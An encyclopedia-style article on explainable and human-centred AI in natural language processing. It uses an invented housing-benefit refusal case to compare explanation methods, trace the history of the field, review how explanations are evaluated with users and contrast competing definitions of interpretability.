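# Human-centred and explainable AI in natural language processing research

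## Background: language systems, explanations and the people who want them

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds systems to read, write and transform human language. Explainable AI research tries to make the outputs of such systems, and of machine learning in general, understandable to people. Human-centred AI is research and design that starts from the needs of the people who use a system or are affected by its decisions, and involves them throughout. The three meet when someone wants to know why a language system produced an output that matters to them. An explanation is information about how a model works, selected and communicated in terms its audience can understand. A good explanation for one person can therefore be a poor one for another, even when the model and the output are the same.

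### What language systems compute

The simplest NLP systems in wide use are text classifiers, which assign a text a label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". A large language model is more general. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the text so far, and produces whole passages by repeating this step. With suitable instructions, the same model can classify, translate, summarise or answer questions. An agent is a language model with access to software tools, so it can also take actions, such as querying a database or sending an email, and the result of one action influences the next.

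Some classifiers need no separate explanation. In its simplest form for text, logistic regression stores one number per word, adds up the numbers for the words in a document and turns the sum into a probability. Anyone who can read the list of numbers, such as +1.2 for "eviction" and −0.8 for "savings", can see why a document got its score. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) lists logistic regression among the "white box" techniques that NLP used to rely on, along with hand-written rules, decision trees and hidden Markov models.

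A neural network turns each token into a long row of numbers and passes these rows through many layers, each of which multiplies its input by stored weights and applies a nonlinear function. Individual weights are hard to interpret because a large language model has billions of them, and the effect of a weight in the tenth layer depends on what the previous nine layers computed for that particular text. Individual neurons are also hard to interpret. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, and that those concepts can combine in nonlinear ways that make them hard to separate.

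Secrecy is only part of the difficulty. A developer with the model's weights can inspect and change any of them and see how the output changes, which is far more freedom than a neuroscientist has with a brain. Even so, the developer may be unable to explain why the model returned "refuse" for a particular letter.

### A housing-benefit case

The following case is invented, including the council, its rules and its model. A council pays housing benefit to people on low incomes who owe rent. Its rules accept rent owed to a relative, provided the two have a written agreement. Applicants describe their circumstances in their own words. A language model reads each statement and recommends "award" or "refuse" to a caseworker, who makes the decision. One applicant writes:

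> I lost my warehouse job in March. Since then I have been staying with my sister. I pay her £90 a week for the room, and we signed an agreement in April.

The model recommends refusal, which looks wrong under the council's own rules. Four people ask why, and they want to know different things.

| Person | Part in the case | The question behind "why?" |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | User: works with the model's outputs | Should I follow this recommendation, or is this a case the model gets wrong? |
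| Applicant | Affected person: may never see the system | What counted against me, and can I correct or contest it? |
| Auditor | Checks the system on behalf of others | Does the system refuse people on grounds the rules do not allow, and does it do so more often for some groups? |
| Developer | Builds, trains and repairs the system | What in the model or its training data produces this refusal, and what should I change? |

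The council is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system and is responsible for it. Its caseworker has perhaps ten minutes and one file to work from. The auditor needs to find patterns across thousands of files, and even a clear explanation of a single refusal is of little help with that. The applicant has the most at stake but the least access. They cannot see the model or compare their file with others, and may not know that a model was involved.

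Public agencies are rapidly adopting AI for critical decisions, including those about benefits eligibility and housing services, according to the description of a session on public-sector AI in the workshop list of CHI 2026 (2025), the yearly conference on human-computer interaction.

### Kinds of explanation

Danilevsky and colleagues reviewed 50 papers from seven years of the main NLP conferences and classified them in two ways. A *local* explanation concerns one output, while a *global* one concerns how the model works across all inputs. A *self-explaining* method draws the explanation from the process of making the prediction, while a *post-hoc* method needs a separate step after the output. Of the 50 papers, 46 used local explanations, partly because the survey focused on end users who want to know how a model arrived at a result. Local explanations suit the caseworker and the applicant,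 who each care about one file, but the auditor's question is closer to a global one.

**Feature attribution** gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. It was the most common technique in the survey, with 29 papers, all of which displayed the scores as some form of highlighting. For the housing application, the screen might show "staying with my sister" in dark red and "warehouse" in a pale tint. LIME, a well-known method from 2016, computes such scores by making many altered copies of the text, recording the model's output for each copy, and fitting a simple model (usually a linear one) to those results. The simple model's weights become the scores. Danilevsky and colleagues warn that the simple model and the original may reach the same outputs in entirely different ways. Highlighting also shows the caseworker only which words mattered, so the caseworker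 has to guess how the model used them.

A **rationale** is a passage of the input, or a short written text, offered as the reason for the output. Here, the passage could be the applicant's whole second sentence. The written text could be "The applicant lives with family and owes no rent", which reads much like a note from a colleague. That text contradicts the applicant's statement, and a caseworker who checks it against the file would notice. The highlighted words alone might not have prompted that check.

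A **counterfactual example** is a changed input that leads to a different output. Suppose somebody replaces "staying with my sister" with "renting a room from my sister", leaves the rest alone, and the recommendation becomes "award". This gives the auditor something to investigate, because the two phrases describe the same arrangement and the council's rules treat them alike. The result is more awkward for the applicant, who learns a phrase to use next time but nothing about their entitlement.

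A **reasoning trace**, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before its answer. For this application, it might read: "The applicant is staying with a relative. The payment looks like a contribution to household costs. There is no rent liability, so the claim should be refused." Older AI programs worked by explicit logical steps, and their traces listed the steps that had led to the result. A language model's trace is itself output, written token by token by the same network that produces the answer. The answer comes after the trace and can depend on it, so the trace may well contain the real grounds for the refusal, but the presence of a trace doesn't prove that it does.

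**An account of internal components** describes which parts of the network produce a behaviour and how. In the standard small example, which Saphra and Wiegreffe use, a model is given "ABABA" and predicts "B". Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain attention heads, components that draw information from earlier positions in the text. Some heads locate an earlier "A", and others attend to the token after it, "B". Researchers call this arrangement induction heads. The account is partial even for this short input, because it leaves out how the model recognises a repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to "B" to predicting it. In the housing case, the developer might find a group of components that respond to any mention of living with family, switch them off, and find that the refusal becomes an award. That would be real progress on the developer's question,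 but the caseworker could not use the finding.

These kinds overlap in practice, and there are others. Some systems explain by example, and would show the caseworker similar earlier applications. Danilevsky and colleagues also separate deriving an explanation, usually the work of AI scientists and engineers, from presenting it, which they would ideally leave to user interface designers. The same attribution scores can be shown as a table of decimals or as coloured words, and the survey describes this choice as crucial to the explanation's success.

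### How the research formed

The builders of early symbolic programs based explanations on inference traces. Gunning and Aha recounted in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that these explanations fell short of what users needed, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation by itself. This is still true of neural networks.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched its four-year explainable-AI programme in May 2017. It was meant for end users who depend on a system's recommendations or actions, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide which alerts to pursue. Eleven teams built explainable models and interfaces, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha insisted that explanations be judged by how they aid people, so the evaluation plan had users carry out tasks under four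 conditions: with full explanations, with partial ones, with none, and with an ordinary system that could not explain itself. The measures included satisfaction, the user's mental model of the system, task performance and appropriate trust. The programme wanted users to be able to answer questions such as when the system fails and when to trust it, which is nearly the caseworker's question word for word. Gunning and Aha's account includes nobody in the applicant's position. They also described an apparent tension between a model's accuracy and its explainability, and illustrated it with a graph they called notional because it shows an expected relationship rather than measurements.

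Meanwhile, NLP researchers were studying how neural language models work internally, for their own reasons. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace focused studies of linguistic structure in these models back to 2016. The first BlackboxNLP workshop met in Brussels on 1 November 2018 (Association for Computational Linguistics, proceedings of *The 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP*, 2018). The organisers, Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, reported 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019).

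Most of the questions at that workshop were ones a researcher would ask. In the best paper, Giulianelli and colleagues studied how a language model keeps track of whether a subject is singular or plural. They trained a second, small model to read this information off the language model's internal states, then used the small model's mistakes to nudge those states, which improved the language model's predictions. A few contributors did consider the people who would read explanations. Croce and colleagues built a classifier that justified each decision by showing the training examples that had most influenced it, and asked human annotators to assess the justifications.

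Two years later the subject joined the main programme of the 2020 ACL conference as "Interpretation and Analysis of Models for NLP", one of four new tracks in a total of 25. The chairs explained in ACL's *The 58th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2020) that understanding the behaviour of the best models had become critical while the community pushed for performance. Saphra and Wiegreffe read the new track as a sign of mainstream success for people who had often struggled to find an audience. Soon afterwards a second community, called mechanistic interpretability, turned from image models to language models and developed largely in parallel.

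Attention to users entered NLP research through human-computer interaction. The first workshop to join the two fields took place on 20 April 2021, and the introduction to its proceedings, ACL's *Bridging Human–Computer Interaction and Natural Language Processing* (2021), points to the growing number of people who use NLP applications in everyday life. The fourth met in Suzhou in November 2025, and explanation is one of many topics in ACL's *Proceedings of the Fourth Workshop on Bridging Human-Computer Interaction and Natural Language* (2025). One paper presents TripleCheck, a tool that breaks a model's biomedical answer into single factual claims and marks which of them the retrieved sources and a medical knowledge graph support. Another compares a form-based government app with a voice-based prototype for finding out about Indian welfare schemes, and reports that the conversational design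 better fitted the habits of its 15 low-income participants. The sample is small, but it consists of people whom NLP benchmarks seldom include.

A parallel series of workshops at CHI was devoted to human-centred explainable AI. The call for the first, held online on 9 May 2021, invited discussion of who the human in explainable AI is and how goals and settings change what an explanation has to do (HCXAI, 2021). *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)* (2023), the organisers' summary of the third workshop in April 2023, held that who opens the black box matters at least as much as how. The fourth workshop's summary, *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, raised the question of whether opening the box was still a realistic goal for large language models. The sixth workshop, on 13 April 2026, turned to agents. Its organisers argue in the CHI 2026 programme that existing methods suit systems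 with a single output and cannot handle agents that plan several steps and use tools with real consequences. In the council's case, such an agent would draft the refusal, send it and close the file.

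## What human-centred research on language systems asks for

Many research groups that study explanations for language systems call their work human-centred, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Capel and Brereton (2023) reviewed the peer-reviewed papers that use the term or a close variant and found considerable ambiguity about what it means to frame, design and evaluate AI in this way. This ambiguity has practical consequences for explanations, because the meaning of the term determines who decides what needs explaining.

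### A definition, and three things it is not

Some researchers define human-centred AI by its purpose. In *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2021) wanted technology that amplifies human agency instead of eroding it, with greater human control even as automation increases. His essay, published in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, goes back to public debates he held in early 1997 with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Maes looked forward to software agents that act unprompted, based on a user's interests. Shneiderman preferred designs that give users a high level of understanding and control. In his view, users need understanding so that they can exercise control, so a caseworker who understands the council's housing-benefit model perfectly but cannot overrule it has gained little.

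Others define human-centred design by its process. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a framework from Stanford University, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe it as work in which users and other stakeholders have a central part in conceiving, building, evaluating and deploying a system. They contrast this with design that attends to general user needs, such as transparency, in only a small part of the process. Their four working principles are to centre real people and their experiences, solve the core problem, treat everything as part of an interconnected system, and keep making prototypes.

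The definition given at the start combines a purpose (meeting people's needs) with a process (involving them throughout). The process is easier to check than the purpose. *Human-Centric Research for NLP* (Kotnis, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2022) uses it as a test, counting research as human-centric if people other than the researchers actively participate in the project. The test is clear but lenient. A project might pass after one conversation with one caseworker, and the wording doesn't require that conversation to change anything.

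Explanation tools need to be useful as well as usable. Twenty people rated *EvalxNLP* (2025), a software framework for comparing explanation methods, on five-point scales for usability and satisfaction. They found its results easy to interpret, especially if they had more NLP experience. Such ratings show developers whether people can work the tool, but not whether anyone needed the explanations. A caseworker could give top ratings to a screen of highlighted words and still not know whether to follow the recommendation.

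Training on human preference ratings is also different from human-centred research, although the two sound similar. Developers ask annotators to rank a language model's outputs, then train the model towards the higher-ranked ones. Ziems and colleagues point out that the annotators' judgements become the "human preferences" that guide the model, while a project manager or a client often chooses which values take priority. Kotnis and colleagues object to ordinary crowdsourcing on similar grounds, since workers cannot raise problems outside the task the researcher has set. Annotators for the council might well prefer a short, polite refusal letter to a long one, but the applicant wants somewhere to send the signed agreement, and ranking letters would not reveal that need.

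In its broadest use, the term roughly means "good for people". Stanford HAI's *What is Human-Centered AI?* describes an approach that prioritises human needs, values and well-being throughout development and deployment, and Xu's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes systems that serve, augment and empower humans rather than harm or replace them. A project can meet these aims without any contact with users. A model that halved the waiting time for housing benefit would help many people even if its developers had never met an applicant. The broad use also treats "humans" as one party. *Making sense of the ‘Human’ in human‑centered AI* (2025) draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt to argue that the discussion neglects the political side of human life. The council's case has such a side, because the finance office and the applicant want different things from the same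 decision.

### Four groups of people

Ziems and colleagues begin by asking who the humans are. They distinguish data workers, model developers, end users and indirect stakeholders, meaning people affected by a system they don't operate. In the housing case, the caseworker is an end user and the applicant is an indirect stakeholder.

The people involved include data workers as well as the four who asked "why?" about the refusal. Data workers include annotators, moderators who look for harmful outputs, and data subjects, whose writing ends up in the training data, often without their knowledge or consent. For the council, these might be the temporary staff who labelled old applications "award" or "refuse", and the former applicants who wrote them. If the staff were instructed to treat money paid to relatives as a contribution to household costs, the model learned its mistake from their labels,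 and talking to one labeller could explain the refusal faster than spending a month studying the network's components.

The category of indirect stakeholders is less satisfactory. For a model that helps physicians write clinical notes, Ziems and colleagues list patients, families, insurers and hospital administrators together, which would put the refused applicant in the same group as the council's finance director. They admit that no formula determines whom to prioritise. They advise asking who has little voice in the design, who is most likely to suffer harm, and who might benefit in unintended ways, and involving the most consequential stakeholders early. The applicant comes well ahead of the finance director on the first two questions.

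### Why opening the black box may not be enough

In *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*, published in The Gradient, Georgia Institute of Technology researcher Upol Ehsan recounts a consulting job. A technology company had built an AI system to help security analysts manage firewalls, which control traffic in and out of a network. People open ports in a firewall and forget to close them, which weakens security over time. The system was accurate and explained its decisions in technical terms, but almost none of the analysts used it. The team's director assumed that a better model with better-written rationales would solve the problem.

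Ehsan interviewed, surveyed and observed the people involved. They objected to how the system distributed blame. If a recommendation turned out wrong, only the analyst would suffer for it, and analysts had no legitimate way to contest recommendations, so the safest course was to ignore the system. They wanted to see which colleagues had done what with similar recommendations, when, and why. Ehsan calls this social transparency. He writes that engagement rose sharply after the company introduced a version of it, but he gives no figures and reports no comparison group. The interviews and design sessions had also given the analysts a say in the tool, which may explain some of the change.

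Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, made a general argument about large language models from this and similar work. Set out as premises, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The people who most need explanations cannot inspect the models, because companies run them on their own servers and let outsiders only send inputs and receive outputs.
2. Even with full access, the raw weights and activations (the numbers a network computes for a particular input) would mean nothing to most people.
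3. Models do not do the work by themselves. People working with models do, so an account of the model alone leaves part of the system unexplained.
4. A useful explanation is an actionable one, which means that it widens the range of informed things a person can do, and much of what people need in order to act lies outside the model.

They conclude that transparency about the algorithm is not enough, and that research on explanation should also examine what surrounds the system.

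The claim about access is true of anyone who uses a commercial chatbot, but not of the company's own engineers or of an organisation that runs a model whose weights are public. Ziems and colleagues cite a study in which interviews with reporters, editors and executives suggested using an open model, which a newsroom could adapt to its own tasks, instead of a commercial service. The council's access therefore depends partly on what it buys and what it writes into the contract.

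Ehsan and Riedl argue that the raw values of a model's weights are meaningless unless somebody turns them into a picture or summary that lay people can follow. They ask what good it would do Nadeem, a schoolboy who hopes ChatGPT can help with his homework, to know what makes neuron 2142 activate. Presumably it would do him none. But a summary of such technical findings can be useful. The council's caseworker can do nothing with a list of network components that respond to mentions of family, but can act on a warning, derived from that list, that the model tends to refuse people who live with relatives and that the file needs checking for a written agreement. Tests on varied inputs might have revealed the same pattern without examining the model's components, but either method requires somebody to do technical work.

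People and models clearly make up one working system, but that premise does not settle whether the information missing in a given case is social or technical. Ehsan and Riedl imagine a software salesman, Aziz, whose pricing tool suggests a figure and lists the features behind it, such as sales quotas and costs. He bids, and the client walks out. Aziz did not know that more than 65% of his colleagues had rejected the tool's price, or that a director had sold the product at a loss because of pandemic budget cuts. Ehsan and Riedl also cite a study of people who use AI in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare, in which such notes from colleagues helped users judge how far to trust the system. But colleagues' records can also mislead. Suppose the council's caseworkers have followed nearly all of the model's refusals in family cases. A new caseworker who looks up that record is reassured by it and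 repeats the error.

Actionability is a sensible standard for explanations to users, and Ehsan and Riedl give good examples of it: changing an input, contesting a decision, and learning when to use the system at all. They also endorse an older idea of Ehsan's, that nobody needs to know how a black box works if its inputs and outputs are enough to yield actionable advice. This seems to overlook that the advice must also be true of the model. If the applicant is told that her savings are too high, she can collect bank statements, but she has wasted a week if the decision in fact depended on the word "sister". Checking whether the advice is true of the model may require somebody to look inside it.

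So a better technical account may still be what is missing, depending on who asks. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025) describes Biecek and Samek's division between explanation for research, exploration and debugging, which is internal and technical, and explanation for responsibility, legality, trust and ethics, which addresses users and society. The developer who has to repair the council's model needs the technical kind, and a record of colleagues' decisions cannot replace it. One of Ehsan and Riedl's own examples also supports the need for technical explanation. A facial recognition system misclassified women of colour more often than other people because of the make-up of its training data. They rightly count this cause as outside the black box, but finding it is ordinary technical work. Their argument shows that opening the box is not enough, but as a reason to stop trying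 to open it, the argument applies mainly to lay users of closed models.

### The method applied to the housing-benefit case

Suppose a research group offers to improve the council's explanations. A widely used ISO standard for human-centred design divides such work into four activities, repeated as needed: analysing the situation in which people will use the system, specifying their requirements, producing a design, and evaluating it.

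The group starts with interviews, before choosing an explanation method. Kotnis and colleagues suggest finding out who operates the system, who owns it, whom it affects most, and what troubles those people. For questions about explanations, interviewers can start from a question bank that Liao and colleagues published in 2020. It lists typical questions people ask about an AI system, such as why it gave this output, why it did not give a different one, and what would happen if the input changed. Liao and colleagues worked with interface and user-experience designers, who know users' questions secondhand, so the group would still have to ask the council's caseworkers and applicants directly. A caseworker might ask, "Did it take the agreement into account?" An applicant might ask, "What do I send you to get this changed?" Highlighted words don't answer the applicant's question, and they answer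 the caseworker's poorly.

Interviews sometimes change the problem that developers set out to solve. Ziems and colleagues describe GPTCoach, a language-model coach for encouraging physical activity. Its developers first interviewed health experts and prospective users. The experts said they avoid unsolicited advice and try to stay "in the passenger seat" while clients work out their own goals. The obvious approach had been to feed the model data about the user and have it produce personalised advice, but the interviews changed the problem, the design and the criteria for success. Interviews at the council might similarly show that applicants care less about the model's reasons than about quickly reaching a person who can reconsider the decision.

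The main difficulties are time and trust. Ziems and colleagues warn that trust with a community can take a long time to build, and that research can take from people without giving anything back. Someone the council has just refused has reason to be wary of a project that carries its name. Interviews with a dozen people can also show that a question exists, but not how common it is.

The next step is a prototype, which need not contain a working model. Kotnis and colleagues recommend simple mock-ups, such as slides showing what the system would do. The group could show caseworkers a screen that reads: "Recommendation: refuse. No rent liability found. The statement mentions an agreement signed in April, which the model may not have used." The group might learn in an afternoon that caseworkers want a link to the relevant sentence, or that they never read past the first line. The weakness is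 that a designer wrote the explanation. Even if caseworkers like it, there may be no existing method that can produce its last sentence accurately for a real model.

After that the group has to find out whether the explanation improves decisions. To keep costs down, Kotnis and colleagues propose starting with automatic checks that the output is reasonable, then running a simplified task with lay people, and only then the real task with the people the system is for. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) offers a design for that last stage, built for people checking legal claims against contracts. In the council's version, a caseworker would read a file, choose whether to reveal the model's recommendation, and record a first decision. The explanation would then appear, and the caseworker would decide again.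 The change between the two decisions is the effect of interest. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues also made participants wait at least 90 seconds before moving on, so that they would make a real attempt at the task.

The files also have to include some that the model gets wrong, because the aim is appropriate reliance, meaning that caseworkers accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones. The comparison should be with a recommendation accompanied by the model's confidence, since this is easy to provide and harder to beat than a recommendation alone.

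An experiment of this kind yields the strongest evidence in the whole process, but caseworkers' time is expensive, which makes it tempting to stop after testing lay participants. Suitable material is also scarce. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues examined 53 datasets for explainability research in NLP, asking whether each had a real application, realistic inputs, and a task that takes people some effort or that they do badly. Seventeen passed. Four remained after they also required more than a low level of risk and removed datasets with quality problems. One popular dataset failed because it consists of questions people don't need a model to answer, such as what a waiter does at the end of a meal. The council has real files, but they hold personal information, and officials may disagree about the right answer on the disputed ones. The experiment also covers only the caseworker, so to test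 the letter, the group would have to give it to applicants and see whether they can identify the document that would change the outcome.

Finally, the group revises the design. The GPTCoach developers ran a laboratory study, then hired trained experts to code every transcript for how well it followed motivational interviewing, the counselling style they had chosen. The system used strategies that were consistent with that style or neutral more than 93% of the time, but the experts' comments revealed gaps between it and skilled human coaches. The developers later built the coach into a mobile app, Bloom, with more conventional features for changing habits. After a revision, the group's experiment is evidence only about the old version. The same is true if the council's supplier updates the model in the spring.

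### How much of this happens in practice

Few papers on explanation go through even half of this process. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large publication database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 used terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128, or 0.7% of the total, had carried one out. The figure is probably much too low, because the search looked in titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user test" or "human evaluation" but omitted "user study", a common term for such an evaluation. Suh and colleagues reply that even if the true number were ten times higher, the share would be only 7%.

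Nauta and colleagues (2022) read fewer papers more closely and found a higher share with user studies. Their review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, covered papers from 2014 to 2020, and 22% of them included user studies. That share stayed at around 20% over the years, while quantitative evaluation in general became more common. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence. Domain experts took part in 23% of the user studies, or about one paper in twenty overall. One in five is the more credible estimate for human evaluation of any kind, because Nauta and colleagues did not depend on the wording of abstracts. Neither count is specific to NLP. Within NLP, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues call evaluations in realistic applications scarce and list eight earlier ones.

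These evaluations vary a lot in quality. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many asked participants little more than a yes-or-no question about whether they considered the method explainable.

Researchers also tend to decide for themselves what to explain and ask users about it afterwards. This was true even of most of the 53 publications that Nguyen, Canossa and Zhu (2024) reviewed in *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated*, all of which involved users in some way. About 85% involved users in evaluation, but only 28% studied their situation or needs beforehand, and 17% did both.

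Research groups differ considerably in how they combine technical work with contact with users. At Stanford, Ziems and colleagues apply the human-centred idea to every stage of a language model's life, including data collection and training, and explanation is one topic among many. GPTCoach comes as close to the full method as any project described here, because its developers began talking to outsiders before designing it and continued after the first test. People's needs shaped the system, though its purpose was coaching and not explanation.

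Researchers at the University of Stuttgart have focused on how people perceive explanations. *Human-centered explainable artificial intelligence for natural language processing* (2024), a thesis from there, combines new methods for question answering with studies of the people who read the results. It reports a mismatch between automatic scores and the quality users perceive, and examines how readers misinterpret heatmaps, which colour words by their importance. It also introduces a questionnaire for measuring how predictable a system seems to its users. Such studies bring researchers into contact with readers of explanations, but by Kotnis and colleagues' standard that contact would count only if the participants also contributed to the research, beyond responding to it.

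Research at the University of Copenhagen's CopeNLU group is weighted more towards technical work. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, collects six papers from the group and its collaborators. Three develop ways to assess explanations. Two of these evaluate highlighted words, and the third examines whether existing measures of faithfulness for reasoning traces are reliable. Two more papers introduce methods for generating written explanations, and both include human evaluations. The sixth is a dedicated user study of how evidence and explanations help people check a model's fact-checking verdicts. Sun holds that an explanation's accuracy about the model, its intelligibility and its usefulness to people are separate qualities, and that each needs its own evaluation. She does not treat the technical papers as a substitute for the user study.

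On its web page, the Human-Centric AI group at NEC Laboratories Europe, a company laboratory in Heidelberg, promises a strong focus on human needs and AI that people can understand and trust. Its featured technology, LLM Explainer, detects unsupported claims in a model's output, explains them and lets users correct them. That could help a caseworker who has to check a summary against a file. But the page mentions no study with users and no outside participants in the research. A short page aimed partly at business customers is weak evidence of how a group works from day to day. Still, the page falls short of the laboratory's own standard. Kotnis and colleagues were working there in 2022 when they wrote that research is human-centric only if people other than the researchers take an active part.

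## How explanation differs from technical interpretability

Much of the technical work at these research groups is called interpretability. Researchers disagree about what the word covers, and this matters in practice. Under some definitions, a finding about a network's components already explains why the model refused the housing-benefit claim, while under others it is only something an explanation could be built from.

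### Competing definitions

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that "interpretability" had no formal technical meaning and that papers used it to mean different things. He separated transparency, which concerns how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what other information people can get from the model. Transparency can mean that a person could step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure has known properties, such as always reaching the same solution. A person can step through a linear model with twenty word weights but not one with a hundred thousand, so Lipton denied that linear models are inherently interpretable. Post-hoc explanation can be useful without transparency. For example, a diagnostic model might show a doctor similar past cases. People also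 explain their own decisions, although nobody can trace the computations in their brains.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, treated interpretability and explainability as synonyms, but distinguished attributing causes from explaining them. Attribution shows somebody the chain of causes behind a decision, but leaves them to work out an explanation for themselves. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. People rarely want all the causes of an event. They want to know why it happened instead of some other event, which Miller calls the foil, and a good explainer picks the one or two causes that made the difference and words them for the listener. Two people asking about the same refusal can therefore need different answers. The council's caseworker may be asking why the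 model recommended "refuse" and not "award", while a developer who has just seen a nearly identical file succeed is asking why this file failed and that one didn't.

In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) turned Miller's distinction into two definitions for NLP. An interpretability method is any approach that extracts insights into a mechanism of the system. An explanation also communicates those insights to stakeholders in terms they can understand. Their example is SHAP, a method related to LIME that scores each part of an input. Computing the scores is an interpretability method, whereas plotting them and telling readers how to interpret the plot is an explanation. By "mechanism" they mean anything from a single neuron to the whole system, so somebody who changes words in the housing application and records the new recommendations is using an interpretability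 method without examining the network's internals. They kept the definition broad deliberately, pointing out that a regulator may only need to know that a model performs about equally well for two groups of people.

Ziems and colleagues use "interpretability" for how language models operate in general and "explainability" for why a model produced a specific output. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, similarly pair interpretability with "how?" and explainability with "why?". Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, report an older convention in which an interpretable model is one people can understand as it stands, and explainability covers the secondary methods they need to understand more complex models.

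The same result falls into different categories under these definitions. One example is the developer's experiment in the housing case, where switching off the "living with family" components turns the refusal into an award.

| Source | Where the line runs | What the developer's finding is |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Between how the model works and what else it can tell people | A step towards transparency |
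| Miller | Between attributing causes and explaining them | Attribution, until somebody selects from it and conveys it to a person |
| Calderon and Reichart | Between extracting an insight and also communicating it | The output of an interpretability method, until somebody communicates it |
| Ziems and colleagues | Between general workings and specific outputs | Either, depending on whether the developer is studying the model or this refusal |
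| Older convention in Atakishiyev and colleagues | Between models that need no further analysis and models that do | Explainability, because it took a secondary method to obtain |

Calderon and Reichart's distinction is the most useful for separating research on models from research for people, because it depends on whether anyone has communicated a finding, not on where in the network the finding came from. Its weakness is that "understandable terms" is a weak requirement, since a caseworker can understand every word of a statement that is irrelevant to her question. Miller's requirement that the explainer select causes to fit the question excludes such statements.

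### What a full technical account contains

Consider again the model that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B" with the help of induction heads. An attention head computes three rows of numbers for every position in the text: a query, a key and a value. The weight that the last "A", in position 5, places on position $j$ is

$$w_j = \frac{\exp(q_5 \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i=1}^{5} \exp(q_5 \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

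where $q_5$ is the query at position 5, $k_j$ is the key at position $j$, and $d$ is the length of both. The head multiplies the value at each position by its weight and adds up the results, so a large $w_j$ means that the head draws heavily on position $j$.

In the standard account, a head in an earlier layer has already marked each position with the token that came before it, so the "B"s in positions 2 and 4 are marked "preceded by A". The induction head's query at the last "A" matches keys with that mark, so $w_2$ and $w_4$ are large and the head carries the information "B" to position 5. Some researchers now accept only an account that runs from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that few researchers have adopted this standard and that most early mechanistic work, including the work on induction heads, does not meet it.

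The account also needs evidence. A chapter of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a procedure that starts with a hypothesis about which variables the network represents internally. Researchers work out what should happen if the hypothesis is right, then change the network's internals to see whether it does. In this example, blocking the induction head should make "B" less likely, and the same head should favour "C" when the input is "ACACA". By this standard, the chapter classes pictures of attention weights, highlighted inputs and written rationales as useful clues but not mechanistic explanations by themselves.

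A caseworker could not use this technical account. If she wondered why the model wrote "B" and not "C", it would be enough to tell her that "B" had followed "A" both times before. Anyone can check that explanation by typing "ACACA", without access to the network. The technical account also shows where researchers could intervene in the network, and gives some reason to expect the same behaviour with letters nobody has tried. It might eventually help the caseworker too. A model that continues earlier patterns could be more inclined to recommend refusal when the file already contains three old refusals, and she would want to know that. But a five-letter example does not establish this tendency, and somebody would have to test for it on real files.

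### Two research communities and a disputed adjective

The researchers who study networks in this way came from two communities, and neither formed around the needs of lay users. NLP researchers studied attention weights, single neurons and internal states. They read these with probes, which are small trained models like the one Giulianelli and colleagues used. In computer vision, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered to a classification. By 2020, several studies had cast doubt on these maps. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to set his own work apart from saliency. He and other OpenAI researchers were studying circuits, groups of connected components that carry out a task, and published their results in online articles between March 2020 and April 2021. Some of them then moved to Anthropic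 and turned to language models. They compared their work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

This programme was new in computer vision, but Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that in NLP it directly continued existing work and that the real difference was cultural. Many newcomers came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning, because they believed that language models posed an existential risk which deeper understanding might reduce. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the same circles opposed publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know this community existed. When its papers began to appear at academic conferences, they complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing existing tools.

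Attempts to say which work was mechanistic soon ran into trouble. A popular guide that Neel Nanda wrote in 2022 counted activation patching, in which a researcher copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see what changes, as a mechanistic method. It did not count the paper to which Nanda credited the method. By 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe could list four meanings of the word:

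- research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, linking its input to its output;
- any research that describes a network's internals;
- any research by members of the mechanistic community;
- all research on the interpretability of AI, and of language models in particular.

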